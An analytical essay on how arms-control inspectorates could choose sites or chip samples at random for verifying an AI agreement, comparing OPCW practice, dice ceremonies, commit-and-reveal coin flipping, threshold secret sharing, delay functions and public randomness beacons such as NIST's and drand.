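*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) describes how the secretariat makes the selection. Staff check the declarations and run several rounds of simulated selections. They look at how the results are distributed across pools and regions, follow up on anything odd, and correct the data if necessary before freezing it. The Director-General then runs the program that implements the published method, and the branch that plans industry inspections receives the official selection report.

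For 2015, the program had 169 inspections to allocate among 4,278 sites. The secretariat set aside 20%, or 34, for repeat visits, leaving 135 for sites that had never been inspected. The published percentages split those 135 into 114.75, 13.5 and 6.75. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers, as the method directs, gives 115, 14 and 7, which add up to 136. One pool must therefore lose an inspection, but the published text doesn't specify which, so two programmers following it could easily produce different selections.

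Trial runs before the freeze are good practice as long as they can't be used to predict the official run. They catch errors in the data that inspectors might otherwise discover only on arrival. In 2024, errors in the declarations still led inspectors to three of these sites that were not open to inspection. But if the official run reused a trial's random numbers, anyone who had seen the trial could correct the data already knowing the outcome. Neither the 2011 method nor the 2015 presentation names the source of the random numbers.

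The timing also differs from that of New START, under which a team could wait until it had landed to choose a site. The OPCW drew the sites for 2022 on November 5, 2021, so the secretariat held some of the selections for almost 14 months before a team could act on them. One leak could have revealed a year's inspections.

### What member states can check

The latest performance report, OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology for the Selection* (2023), gives member states figures on the inspections planned for 2022. Of the 79 states with sites open to inspection, 42 (53%) were due to receive at least one industry inspection, which met the agreed minimum of 50% but not the preferred 60%. Sites with scores of 100 or more accounted for 22% of all sites and 40% of the planned inspections.

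OPCW acknowledges that the scores have a weak effect. Within pool A, sites scoring below 10 made up 14% of the pool but 25% of the planned inspections. The two-state example suggests this happens because a country with few sites puts the top third of its own sites in pool A however low they score, and the square root then favors those sites.

Besides reading the totals, a member state can score its own sites from its declarations, check whether it received roughly as many visits as the formula predicts, and confirm that the secretariat kept to the Convention's limits. No site may have more than two inspections a year. A state may have at most 20 inspections a year, or three plus 5% of its declared sites if that is lower. This second limit counts these plants together with those that handle one group of listed chemicals.

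A member state has to take several other things on trust:

- that the program matches the published formula and ran on the frozen data
- that the random numbers were fresh and nobody could foresee them
- that the Director-General ran the program once and kept the result
- that the inspections carried out were the ones the program selected

In 2015 a site had, on average, about a 4% chance of selection. A Director-General who repeated the selection until a particular site with that chance came up would need 25 runs on average. The first run would usually be enough to keep such a site off the list. The published results would look the same whether or not anyone did this.

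The last item on the list is difficult because plans change after the draw. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology for the Selection* (2022) records that the pandemic cut inspections to 55 of 169 in 2020 and 38 of 162 in 2021. Somebody had to decide which 55 sites to visit, and a person who can drop two thirds of a random list can exclude any site they choose. The 2022 budget covered 110 inspections, but OPCW assessed the method on a plan of 162 and did not explain how it reduced 162 to 110. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by having inspectors visit sites in the order they were drawn, so that a budget cut removes only the last sites drawn.

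States that reach their limit cause a smaller distortion. The secretariat passes their surplus inspections to other states in the order of the selection, but a member state would need the full order to check that this rule was followed. The limit also makes inspections more predictable for the host. A state with 100 sites and a limit of eight inspections a year knows after the eighth that its other sites won't be inspected until January.

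The preference for uninspected sites has a similar drawback. According to the OPCW, three quarters of the states have almost no uninspected sites left, and within a few years only four or five states will have many. A national list of 40 data centers would run out much sooner. At 18 visits a year, all to uninspected sites, only four would remain at the start of the third year, and the host could tell which sites would be inspected next.

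### Reasons to let the inspectorate choose

The host supplies only the list and has no say in the selection, so it cannot withhold its part of a joint seed or try different versions of an input until it gets a result it likes. Little can go wrong technically, because a team leader with a sealed envelope does not depend on software, keys or a network connection. Diplomats can also understand the whole procedure without a cryptographer's help.

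An inspectorate that chooses freely can also act on what it knows. Suppose one of the 40 data centers on a national list has shipped its chips elsewhere. A single random draw has a 2.5% chance of picking it. If satellite images, shipping records or an informant correctly narrow the suspects to four, the inspectorate has a 25% chance of visiting it first and is certain to reach it by the fourth visit. Eighteen random draws, with repeats allowed, would have a 63% chance of missing it.

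The Chemical Weapons Convention tried to include such knowledge in a random draw by making proposals from member states one of the weighting factors. Sengupta and Hassan describe a 2004 plan from the United States and Switzerland under which governments would award nomination points to sites. Member states never agreed on how to include proposals, and the 2011 method leaves them out. The omission is understandable, because a government could nominate a rival's factories for commercial or political reasons, and the draw would make that choice look impartial.

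Using intelligence to choose sites also has drawbacks. Naming a site tells the host that the inspectorate suspects it, and if the first visit is to the only site where the host is cheating, the host will start looking for the informant. If inspectors choose sites based on satellite images, the host can gain some influence over the selection by staging suspicious activity at a harmless data center.

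### Human choices and random ones

An inspectorate that is free to choose what to inspect can still choose at random, in private. New START did not stop either side from doing this, and a host facing a team that did could only have guessed what it would pick. Officials who pick by judgment are likely to be more predictable than they believe, because people who try to act randomly tend to avoid repeats and spread their choices too evenly.

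If inspectors draw 18 visits a year at random from 40 sites, with repeats allowed, they will visit at least one site more than once in 99% of years, and the same site twice in a row in 35% of years. Few officials would choose the same site twice in a row on purpose, since it looks like either harassment or a clerical error. But if the host notices that inspectors never return within a few months, it can safely keep its violations at whichever data center they have just left, moving them after every visit.

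Officials have other habits that a host could learn. They may prefer large sites, sites near an airport or good hotels, or sites where the last team found something odd. Some of these preferences are sensible, but each makes the remaining sites safer places for the host to hide violations. A host that keeps records of past visits is well placed to find the pattern, and it has more reason to look for one than the inspectorate does.

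Choosing sites by judgment also limits what the results can show. Suppose all 18 visits find everything in order, and that a visit to a site with a violation always exposes it. If the visits were random and 7 of the 40 sites had violations, the chance of 18 clean visits would be only 3%, so the inspectorate can say with some confidence that fewer than 7 sites have violations. If officials chose the visits themselves, they can vouch only for the sites they saw. Clean results at the most suspicious sites are some evidence about the others, but its strength depends on how good the officials' suspicions were, which outsiders cannot judge.

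Sites can have unequal chances of selection, provided that everyone knows those chances. If large data centers are five times as likely to be selected as small ones, a statistician can give each finding at a small site five times the weight and still estimate the total number of missing chips. The OPCW's formula would allow this, but later decisions about which inspections to carry out change the real chances by an unknown amount.

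### Can the results reveal bias?

A host that cannot check the draw can still count visits. Suppose one operator owns 8 of the 40 sites, and the inspectorate secretly doubles the chance that each visit goes to one of them, from the fair 20% to 40%. In a year of 18 visits, the operator would receive an average of 7.2 instead of 3.6.

Fair draws also produce some years with many visits, so the operator needs a threshold for complaining. By the usual 5% standard, it should complain only about a count that fair selection would reach or exceed in at most 5% of years. Fair selection would produce seven or more visits in 5.1% of years and eight or more in 1.6%, so the threshold is eight. If the inspectorate selects the operator at double the fair rate, the operator receives eight or more visits in only 44% of years, so in most years it would not meet the standard for complaining.

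The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other kinds of bias. Each row assumes independent draws in which a site can be drawn more than once.

| What the inspectorate does | Visits needed as evidence | Chance of getting that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the rate for an operator with 20% of sites, one year | 8 or more of 18 | 44% |
| Doubles the rate for the same operator, two years | 12 or more of 36 | 84% |
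| Halves the rate for the same operator, one year | 0 of 18 | 15% |
| Doubles the rate for a single site, one year | 3 or more of 18 | 6% |

A second year of data helps a lot in the first case, but by then the operator has had two years of extra inspections, and the inspectorate may already have learned what it wanted. It is almost impossible to detect whether the inspectorate is targeting a single site or protecting one, and protection is what a third country worried about collusion would want to detect. A fair draw leaves any given site unvisited in 63% of years, so even a year with no visits can't prove that the inspectorate was avoiding it.

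The OPCW's figures show the same difficulty in practice. States with between 105 and 160 declared sites were due to receive two to nine inspections in 2022. A state due to receive nine could not tell from the count alone whether it had been unlucky, had more relevant plants, or had been targeted.

Counting visits can also produce false accusations. If five operators each own 20% of the sites and all apply the threshold of eight, one of them will have apparent proof of bias in about 8% of years when the selection is fair.

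## Generating the random number jointly

A host learns too little from counting visits to judge whether the inspectorate chose fairly. It has much less need to count if it helps generate the random seed. The two sides can generate the seed together in one room with dice or lottery balls, or remotely by exchanging a few short messages.

### Dice and lotteries

Some US states roll dice to start their election audits. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) describes how randomly picked state employees in Georgia rolled 20 ten-sided dice on November 12, 2026, to begin an audit in 20 counties. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) legally requires a 20-roll ceremony. Counties upload their ballot lists, with hashes, by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election. Three days later, the Secretary of State's office holds a public meeting and picks attendees at random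 to roll the die in turn. It publishes the resulting seed immediately and the selected ballots before midnight. The 2025 seed was 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025).

Twenty decimal digits give about 66 random bits. Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, warns that small seeds give an attacker an advantage. Generating a 256-bit seed takes 78 rolls of a ten-sided die, or about six and a half minutes at one roll every five seconds.

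Dice can also pick the entries directly, without a seed. Cordero, Wagner and Dill proposed this for election audits in 2006, and *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008) describes a simplified version. Each official rolls one ten-sided die, which supplies one digit of the entry's number. A list of 10,000 chips, numbered 0000 to 9999, needs four dice and one joint roll for every chip in the sample, plus another roll whenever a number repeats. A sample of 59 chips would take about 5 minutes, and a sample of 300 about 25 minutes.

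However, one loaded die can ruin the whole sample. Suppose a host official rolls a die that never shows a digit below five. No chip whose number contains only the digits 0 to 4 can then be drawn, whichever position the die fills. There are 625 such numbers, so a host that knows the order of the list could take all 500 of its missing chips from them, and the inspectors would never draw one.

Brazil has used lotteries to choose whole towns for audit, which is closer to choosing data centers. According to IDP's *Brazilian electoral system*, the federal comptroller's office (CGU) began the program in 2003 with 26 municipalities, each in a different state, and invited the press and local people to witness the lotteries. For its 24th draw, on July 24, 2007, CGU selected 60 municipalities in an auditorium of Caixa Econômica Federal, the state-owned bank that runs the national lottery. The program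 seems to have had some effect on behavior, as *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%.

Under a CGU (2016) rule, software makes the selection using a seed from the last Federal Lottery result before the event, so the list has to be final before that lottery takes place. The rule specifies the 64-bit version of the algorithm because 32-bit machines behave differently.

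### What witnesses can confirm

People who attend a ceremony can confirm that the office published the numbers that came up. With the list and the rule, they can also recompute the selection, but they can't confirm that the dice or balls were fair. *A publicly verifiable protocol for random number generation* (Penna and van de Graaf, 2017) describes the Pennsylvania lottery of 1980, in which cheats used balls of different weights to favor certain numbers, and another lottery whose organizers had to contend with bribed children and marked balls.

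Testing the dice beforehand offers only limited protection. Calandrino and colleagues point out that a dishonest participant may swap dice between the test and the roll, or leave a trace of adhesive on one side, and that whoever examines the dice first can tamper with them before the next person does. Colorado used 20 dice in 2025 and rolled each of them once, so nobody could tell from the published digits whether one was loaded. People watching remotely see even less, as in 2022, when staff rolled the dice and the public watched a live stream, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2022).

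Expanding a seed makes a loaded die less harmful, but the last roll is still vulnerable. After 19 digits, only ten seeds are possible, and a laptop can compute all ten selections before the last roll. If 500 of 10,000 chips are missing, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the ten samples contains no missing chip, in which case a host official who can control the last roll would know which digit to aim for.

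Calandrino and colleagues propose a ceremony without this weakness. Each participant takes home five ten-sided dice, or uses dice from a source they trust, and rolls all five ten times in private. They write down the 50 digits, seal them in a signed envelope and drop it into a transparent locked box. Officials later open every envelope in front of observers, and a computer combines the digits into a seed, for instance by hashing them.

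Each envelope holds about 166 random bits, enough to make the seed unpredictable even if all the other participants cheat, so a host that trusts its own dice doesn't have to trust anyone else's. The dice can also be heavily biased. If each could land on only three of its ten faces, an envelope would still hold about 79 bits.

Once an envelope is in the box, its owner can't take it back or refuse to open it. But anyone who can get into the box unseen can read the numbers early, so both sides need to watch the box from the first envelope to the last. The method suits two delegations already in the same building, but delegations in different countries need a commitment that works at a distance.

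### Coin flipping by telephone

In 1981, the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how two people who don't trust each other can flip a coin by telephone. In his example, a divorced couple in different cities want to decide who gets the car. If one flips a coin and reports the result, the other has no reason to believe it.

The modern form of his solution combines two numbers using XOR, an operation that compares them bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the inspectorate contributes 1011 and the host contributes 0110, the result is 1101, which is binary for 13. This selects site 13 from a list of 16 sites numbered from 0.

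If the two sides simply sent each other their numbers, whoever sent last could force any result, as Syta, Jovanovic and colleagues show in *Scalable Bias-Resistant Distributed Randomness*. For example, if the host sees 1011 and wants site 2, which is 0010, it sends 1001. Blum's solution is to have one side commit first. As Penna and van de Graaf describe it, A sends a commitment to her number, B replies with his number in the clear, and A then opens the commitment. B has to choose his number without knowing A's, and A can't change hers after seeing his.

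In the symmetrical version, usually called commit and reveal, both sides commit:

1. Each side generates 256 random bits in private.
2. Each side signs and publishes a hash of its own name, the number of the draw and its random bits.
3. Once both hashes are public, each side discloses its bits.
4. Anyone can check the bits against the hashes and XOR them to get the seed.

The bits need no separate salt, because nobody can guess a 256-bit random number. Without the names, the host could copy the inspectorate's hash and publish it as its own. When the inspectorate disclosed its bits, the host would disclose the same ones. The XOR of two identical strings is all zeros, so the host would have known the seed from the start. With the names included, the copied hash would fail the check in step 4. The number of the draw prevents either side from reusing an old commitment.

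### Why one honest contribution is enough

Suppose the host cheats and always contributes 0110. The inspectorate tosses a fair coin four times, so each of its 16 possible strings is equally likely. XOR with 0110 turns those 16 strings into 16 different results, so each result also has a chance of 1 in 16. The same is true of any other string the host might choose.

The result stays random even if all but one of the participants collude. If nine states collude and a tenth contributes honestly, the XOR of the nine contributions is a fixed string, and the tenth state's random bits still make every result equally likely. This holds only if all ten states open their commitments and the honest contribution is random and stays secret until the others have committed. If the host has tampered with the inspectorate's random number generator, it can know the inspectorate's bits in advance and choose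 its own bits to produce the result it wants. The inspectorate's delegation could instead roll dice in a closed room, which is slow but lets it see where its number came from.

For the same reason, an outsider learns little from watching two parties that may be colluding. If the United States and China wanted to spare each other's suspect sites, they could agree on both numbers beforehand and then follow all four steps correctly, leaving no sign of collusion in the transcript. A third country can rule this out by contributing its own number, and it then has to trust only its own random bits. But each additional contributor is another party that could refuse to open.

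### A related design for monitoring data centers

The AI verification proposal *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) already includes such a protocol. It describes a device that would sit on the data links between an AI cluster and the outside world and hash all the data that passes through, so that the inspectorate could later ask the host to account for that data.

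Here the random numbers are used to overwrite parts of network messages, not to choose a site or a chip. A host could hide information, such as the results of a forbidden computation, in header fields whose values the sender can choose freely, like port numbers and session identifiers. The device therefore replaces those values with random ones. If one side controlled the random values, it could use them to send hidden messages, so each side supplies its own number generator. The two generators commit to lists of values, then reveal and combine them, for example by XOR. Both sides can then watch the device's output through passive optical splitters and check that it used the agreed values in order.

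Neither side has to trust a processor the other built. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The design is still conceptual, and the whole setup needs testing.

The generators prepare their values in bulk so that no message has to wait for a coin flip. Similarly, the inspectorate and the host could exchange commitments for a year of draws at one meeting and open one pair at each visit. But if the host then stole the inspectorate's file of unopened numbers, it would know the seed of every remaining draw.

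### Withholding

In commit and reveal, one party has to open last. If the inspectorate opens first, the host knows both numbers and can compute the selection before anyone else. If it doesn't like the result, it can report a power failure or a corrupted file and ask for a new draw. Syta and colleagues distinguish between a result that is unbiased when a run of the protocol succeeds and one that stays unbiased when the parties rerun the protocol until it produces a result, and commit and reveal achieves only the first.

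Suppose a host has ten sites and wants to hide one of them. A single fair draw has a 10% chance of selecting that site. If the host can force one redraw, inspectors reach the site only if it comes up twice in a row, which has a 1% chance. With two redraws, the chance is 0.1%. Over 18 visits a year, the chance of at least one visit to the hidden site falls from 85% to 17% if the host can force one redraw per visit. The host would need to refuse fewer than two draws a year on average, and inspectors could easily mistake those refusals for technical trouble.

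The same trick works much less well for serial numbers. With 500 of 10,000 chips missing, one redraw lowers the chance of detection only from 95% to 91%. A host that kept refusing until it got a clean sample would need about 20 draws on average, too many to plausibly blame on power failures.

An inspectorate that reveals its number last can also withhold it to force a redraw. If it wants to inspect a particular one of the ten sites, one redraw raises the chance of selecting that site from 10% to 19%.

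Blum's original order, in which the inspectorate commits and the host replies in the clear, offers partial protection because the host never learns the result before the inspectorate does. The host can still refuse to reply, but it gains nothing by refusing when it knows nothing about the selection. Only the inspectorate can see the result and then refuse to open its commitment. For chips this seems a reasonable trade, since inspectors usually have little reason to prefer one serial number to another. This order would not reassure a host that suspects espionage or a third country that suspects collusion.

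### Cleve's theorem

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't remove this problem just by exchanging more messages. Suppose they flip a coin over r rounds of messages, and an honest party must end up with heads or tails even if the other stops responding. At least one party can then bias the other's result by an amount at least proportional to 1/r.

At the start neither party knows the result, and at the end both do. Since they take turns sending messages, at some point one of them must know noticeably more than the other and can bias the result by quitting then. In commit and reveal, all of the knowledge arrives in one step, so quitting is very effective. Spreading it over more rounds reduces the bias, and Moran, Naor and Segev showed in 2009 that a suitable protocol with r rounds can bring it down to the order of 1/r. But halving the bias takes about twice as many rounds, and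 no number of rounds removes it entirely.

The theorem applies only when the honest party must produce a result after the other quits. A treaty can instead let the draw end without a result and record who refused. The transcript would contain two signed commitments and only one opening, so other states could see which side had stopped. Both sides would need to post their openings in a common place, or the host could claim that it sent its number and the inspectorate lost it. The theorem also doesn't account for penalties, which may deter the host from biasing the draw if they outweigh what it would gain.

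The theorem also does not apply when there are several participants and most are honest, or when nobody can compute the result until it is too late to quit. Threshold secret sharing relies on an honest majority, and slow functions rely on the delay.

### Treating refusal as a violation

The simplest remedy is to set a deadline and treat a missed opening as a breach of the agreement, whatever the excuse. The penalty needs some thought, because after a refusal the inspectorate doesn't have the host's number and so can't tell which site was selected.

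Suppose the penalty for a refusal lets inspectors visit any site they choose. Without leads, they have a 10% chance of picking the hidden one, so refusing still effectively gives the host a redraw. If they may visit five of the ten sites, the chance rises to 50%. But the host refuses only when the hidden site comes up, so its overall risk of exposure in that draw is 5%, half the 10% it would face if it never refused. To remove the incentive, inspectors would have to visit all ten sites, or the agreement would have to treat a refusal as seriously as the discovery of a hidden site.

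Such a severe penalty would also fall on a side that lost its number by accident, so each side should keep several copies, on paper as well as on disk, and in more than one place. If the inspectorate refuses to reveal its number, it could lose one of its yearly visits. With a quota of 18, it could still refuse a few times to reach a site it badly wanted, so the agreement would also need to limit the number of refusals.

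### Sharing the number among trustees

Another remedy is threshold secret sharing, which makes the host's cooperation unnecessary. It splits a secret among several trustees so that any group of a set size can rebuild it, while smaller groups learn nothing.

For example, the owner can hide the secret 5 in the line 5 + 3x. The owner computes the line's values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, divides each by 17, and gives the remainders, 8, 11, 14 and 0, to four trustees. Any two trustees can work out the line and its value at x = 0, which is the secret. A single trustee who holds the 8 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has one line that gives 8 at x = 1. To require more trustees, the owner uses a curve of higher degree. A real system would use a very large prime number instead of 17.

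In a draw, every participant would split its number and distribute the shares to the trustees before anyone revealed a number. If the host then refused to reveal its number, the trustees would rebuild it from the shares and complete the draw. The host would therefore have to decide whether to drop out without knowing the result.

A dishonest participant could still hand out inconsistent shares, leading different trustees to rebuild different numbers. Syta and colleagues prevent this by having participants publish values against which each trustee can check its share. Their small-scale protocol, RandShare, needs 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f dishonest ones, and any f + 1 shares are enough to rebuild a missing number. With ten participants, for example, it tolerates three dishonest ones and needs four shares to rebuild a number.

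The method doesn't work for the inspectorate and the host alone. If one share were enough to recover a number, each side could read the other's immediately, and if two were needed, either side could still block the draw. They need outside trustees, who would probably be other states in an AI agreement. With ten participants, a bloc of four could secretly pool its shares and learn the numbers early, so the parties would also have to negotiate who the trustees are.

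Generating the number jointly is fast enough for inspections. Syta and colleagues tested a larger system, RandHound, on 512 servers in groups of 32. It took 240 seconds to produce a random number, and its 4-megabyte transcript took about 76 seconds to check. RandHound's organizer must first publish the details of the run, such as the date and the list of servers, so that it can't secretly rerun the protocol until it likes the result. Publishing a numbered schedule of draws would prevent secret reruns in inspections too.

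### Timed commitments

The cryptographers Dan Boneh and Moni Naor proposed timed commitments in 2000. The party that makes one can open it instantly, while anyone else can force it open with a long computation. That party also proves in advance that the computation will work. A host that refuses to open its commitment can therefore only delay the inspectorate, which can recover the number without the host's help.

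The computation consists of steps that have to happen in order, usually repeated squaring. For example, starting with 2 and keeping only the remainder after dividing each square by 253 gives 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81. Each number depends on the one before, so a thousand computers working together finish hardly sooner than one. Someone who knows that 253 is 11 times 23 can use a shortcut, which is why the owner can open the commitment quickly. Real systems use divisors hundreds of digits long, which outsiders cannot practically factor.

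Forcing the commitment open should take long enough that the inspectorate can't do it before committing to its own number, but a computation that takes a day would stall the draw for a day. A host that opens last also knows the result while the inspectorate is still computing it. If the draw is for 59 serial numbers and a forced opening takes six hours, the host would have six hours to bring back the three or so missing chips in the sample. Timed commitments therefore prevent redraws, but they don't stop the host from using this time to return missing chips unless inspectors are already guarding the racks.

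### Slow functions

The two sides can publish their numbers within a short window, without committing to them first, and compute the seed from both numbers using a function that takes much longer than the window to run. The side that publishes last doesn't have time to work out which number would suit it. Neither side can withhold the result later, because both numbers are public and anyone can finish the computation.

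Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski introduced such a function, Sloth, in 2015. It computes square roots modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Finding a root this way is much slower than checking it. With the prime 23, for example, a square root of 2 is 18, the remainder when 2^6 = 64 is divided by 23. Squaring 18 confirms this, because 324 leaves a remainder of 2. For a 2,048-bit prime, finding a root takes about 2,046 squarings, while checking it takes one. Sloth takes roots many times in a row and scrambles the number between rounds to block algebraic shortcuts.

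Penna and van de Graaf would set Sloth to take five minutes on an ordinary fast computer. They assume the fastest machine in the world would need at least one minute, so contributors would have less than a minute to submit their numbers. Checking the result takes a few seconds.

The paper also describes a two-party version. A sends her number, B must reply with his within a minute, and the seed is the XOR of B's number with the slow function of A's. A can compute the slow function of her number days in advance, so she knows the seed as soon as B replies. If she dislikes it, she can claim that his reply came too late and call off the draw. An independent clock to time B's reply could prevent this, as could putting both numbers into the slow function.

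These schemes depend heavily on the assumption about speed. If the host had a machine ten times faster than the supposed fastest, it could compute the function in six seconds. Parallel computers can't speed up one computation much, but they can try many numbers at the same time. A host with a thousand of these faster machines could test 10,000 numbers within the minute and would almost certainly find one that gave a clean sample. A longer computation gives more protection. If the fastest known machine needs an hour and the window lasts a minute, the host would need a machine 60 times faster to test even one number.

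In 2018, Boneh and colleagues formally defined verifiable delay functions. These take a set number of sequential steps even on a parallel computer, have only one valid output for each input, and come with a proof that others can check far faster than they could repeat the computation. Sloth does not fully meet this definition, because the time needed to check it grows in proportion to the time needed to compute it. Krzysztof Pietrzak and Wesolowski each published constructions based on repeated squaring that same year, with much shorter checks. If the two sides use a product of two primes, as in the example with 253, they must make sure that nobody knows the factors. Mathematical structures called class groups avoid this problem, and the Chia cryptocurrency has run a delay function based on them since 2021.

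Functions built on roots, such as Sloth, have fared worse. In 2024, a team of cryptographers that included Wesolowski showed that parallel computation can speed up several of them, including a successor to Sloth, though their designers had assumed it could not. A treaty that used a slow function today would do better with repeated squaring and a wide safety margin. Even then, a large quantum computer would break the scheme if it relied on a number being hard to factor.

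### Who learns the result, and when

When both sides open their numbers, both learn the seed at once. That is acceptable for serial numbers, as long as the draw takes place after the inspectors are inside the building. A slow function may give the side with the faster computer a lead of a few minutes, which matters little if nobody can move a server during that time.

Generating the number jointly defeats the purpose when choosing a site, because the host would know the destination before the team left. The inspectorate could keep its own number sealed until the team arrived, but it would then know the result before the host did and might want to suppress it. A slow function that ran for the length of the journey would keep the site secret from the host, but the team wouldn't know where to go either.

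## Using a public randomness beacon

The inspectorate and the host can take their seed from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers. They agree on a future time and use the number the service publishes then. If they generated the seed together instead, either of them could refuse to finish. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed beacons in 1983, and NIST gives the signing of contracts between several parties as an early use. The drawback is that both sides have to trust whoever runs the service.

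### One pulse of the NIST beacon

NIST has published random numbers since September 2013 and adopted its present format in 2018. It releases one message, or pulse, every minute. In 2026 NIST still labeled the service a beta version and "work in progress", and the standard behind it, a draft from 2019, was still under development in January 2025. A pulse has 21 fields, of which these matter most for a draw:

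- The time stamp gives the earliest moment at which the beacon may release the pulse.
- The local random value has 512 bits. The beacon makes it by hashing together the output of at least two random number generators.
- The advance commitment is the hash of the local random value that the next pulse will contain.
- The links repeat the output of the previous pulse and of the first pulses in that pulse's hour, day, month and year.
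- The external value, which is optional, is the hash of something the operator could not have known long before, such as a lottery result.
- The signature covers all the fields above.
- The output value is the hash of every other field, including the signature. Users take this as their random number.

Because the pulses are linked, altering an old one would change every later one. A host that saves one pulse on the day of an inspection can check years later that NIST has not rewritten the earlier ones. Fewer than 200 pulses are enough to connect any two that are 50 years apart.

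Outsiders can't check how NIST makes the numbers. NIST's draft describes how a corrupted beacon program could replace the random values with an encrypted counter and share the key with an accomplice. The values would look random to everyone else, but the accomplice could compute them far in advance. The program could also grind, which means requesting signatures on many candidate pulses and releasing the most favorable one. If the signing hardware produced about a million signatures a minute, the program could choose among a million outputs. A host with 500 of its 10,000 chips missing would need only about 20 tries on average to get a sample of 59 that includes none of the missing chips.

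The operator can also stop the service. NIST's beacon stopped on December 26, 2018, during a US government shutdown, and did not resume until late January. NIST planned to keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees at work during the October 2025 shutdown (Friedman 2025, *Shutdown plans*).

A rival state would therefore have good reason to reject this beacon as the only source. China would worry that the United States knew the numbers early when its own data centers were being inspected, or that NIST had steered US inspectors toward a military site in China. China could not rule out either possibility by checking the published pulses, and the United States would have the same objections to a beacon run by a Chinese agency.

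### One round of drand

drand is software that lets several operators run a beacon together. Its largest network belongs to the League of Entropy, whose founding members include Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs and the University of Chile, according to League of Entropy (2020). In 2024 the League had over twenty member organizations, and by July 2026 drand's *Join us as a partner!* counted 15. The League's quicknet network has run since 2023 and publishes a number every three seconds.

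Each operator holds a share of a private signing key, and none has ever held the whole key. All of them contributed to creating it through threshold secret sharing. As drand's *Concepts* explains, each operator signs the round number with its share and broadcasts the partial signature. Anyone who collects enough partial signatures can combine them into a full signature and check it against the network's public key. The random number is the hash of the full signature.

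The earlier secret-sharing example, in which the secret was 5 and the first two trustees held 8 and 11, shows how the combination works. Suppose 5 is now the signing key, and signing means raising a number h, computed from the round number, to the power of the key. The first operator publishes h^8 and the second publishes h^11. Anyone can square the first value and divide by the second, which gives h^16 / h^11 = h^5. This is the signature under the full key, although nobody has rebuilt the key. *Beyond Leaderless* (2026) gives the general formula for any number of operators.

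drand uses a signature scheme called BLS, which allows only one valid signature for each round. The operators therefore can't grind, because they have no alternatives to try. But they could predict the numbers if enough of them colluded. drand requires a threshold of more than half the operators. With 15 operators and a threshold of eight, any eight could secretly rebuild the key and compute every future round. Former operators could do the same if enough of them from one earlier group had kept their shares, because the network issues new shares when its membership changes but keeps the same key.

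With the same threshold, eight operators would have to go offline to stop the network, and that would only delay the result. Once enough operators return, they produce the missed rounds in order, each with the value it would have had on time, so stopping the network doesn't force a redraw.

A rival state would ask how many of the 15 organizations the US government could compel or infiltrate. The parties to an agreement could avoid this question by starting their own drand network. Suppose the United States and its allies run five nodes, China and its partners run five, and neutral states run five. With a threshold of 11, neither bloc can predict the numbers even if every neutral state helps it, but either bloc can stop the network by switching off its five nodes. Lowering the threshold to eight prevents this, but a bloc then needs only three of the neutral nodes to predict every draw.

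The existing drand network is free for anyone to use. League of Entropy lists the network's maintenance plan under a funding program of the cryptocurrency Filecoin. The plan includes on-call staff and runs through the last quarter of 2026. Filecoin depends on drand's numbers, which is a reason for it to keep the network running, but a treaty would probably need a longer guarantee.

### Colorado and Chile

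The University of Colorado and NIST opened a beacon called CURBy to the public in 2025. It gets its randomness from a Bell test, an experiment on pairs of entangled photons. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how the equipment sends the two photons of each pair to stations about 110 meters apart. Each station chooses at random how to measure its photon and records the result before a signal moving at the speed of light could reveal the other station's choice. Over 15 million trials (about a minute), the results match in a way that no prearranged plan could produce. Unless signals can travel faster than light, nobody could have known all the results beforehand.

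The raw results are unpredictable but not evenly distributed, so the university's computers commit to a future drand round and use its number to condense the results into 512 evenly distributed bits. In the first 40 days, the procedure succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or 99.7%. Most pulses took 3.5 to 5.5 minutes. However, the detectors run for only about 17 hours a day, and a request made during servicing takes about seven hours, so a draw that needs a number at a fixed minute should not depend on this beacon.

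NIST runs the experiment, the university processes the data, and drand supplies the final input, so none of them controls the output alone. But the Bell test gives a foreign government little assurance. It relies on the equipment recording measurements faithfully, and NIST notes that Bell tests give this kind of assurance to the people who operate them. A foreign government sees only data files, which a dishonest laboratory could produce with ordinary software. NIST or the university could also compute the output as soon as the drand round appeared, and report a software fault if it disliked the result. A false report would be hard to notice among the genuine failures, of which there were 20 in 40 days.

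The University of Chile's beacon follows NIST's format, so its staff have the same power over its pulses as NIST's staff have over theirs. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a design, inspired by the Chilean beacon, for choosing government officials for financial audits. Each official's chance of selection depends on a risk score computed from private facts, such as salary and years in the job. The organizer publishes commitments to these facts and takes a random fraction from the beacon. If three officials have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1, and a random fraction of 0.64 selects the second official because it falls between 0.2 and 0.7. The organizer then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the choice followed the rule, without revealing the scores. A host could use the same design to weight data centers by chip count while keeping the counts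 confidential.

### Name the number before it exists

Both sides should name which beacon number they will use before the host's list closes. They should include this choice in the public statement described earlier, along with the drawing rule and the root of the frozen list.

Suppose the host freezes its list at 9 a.m. UTC for a draw at noon. Quicknet will publish 3,600 rounds in between, so if the 9 a.m. round is number N, the statement names round N + 3,600. The statement should also identify the network by its public key, because "drand" could mean any of several networks, each of which produces its own random number at noon.

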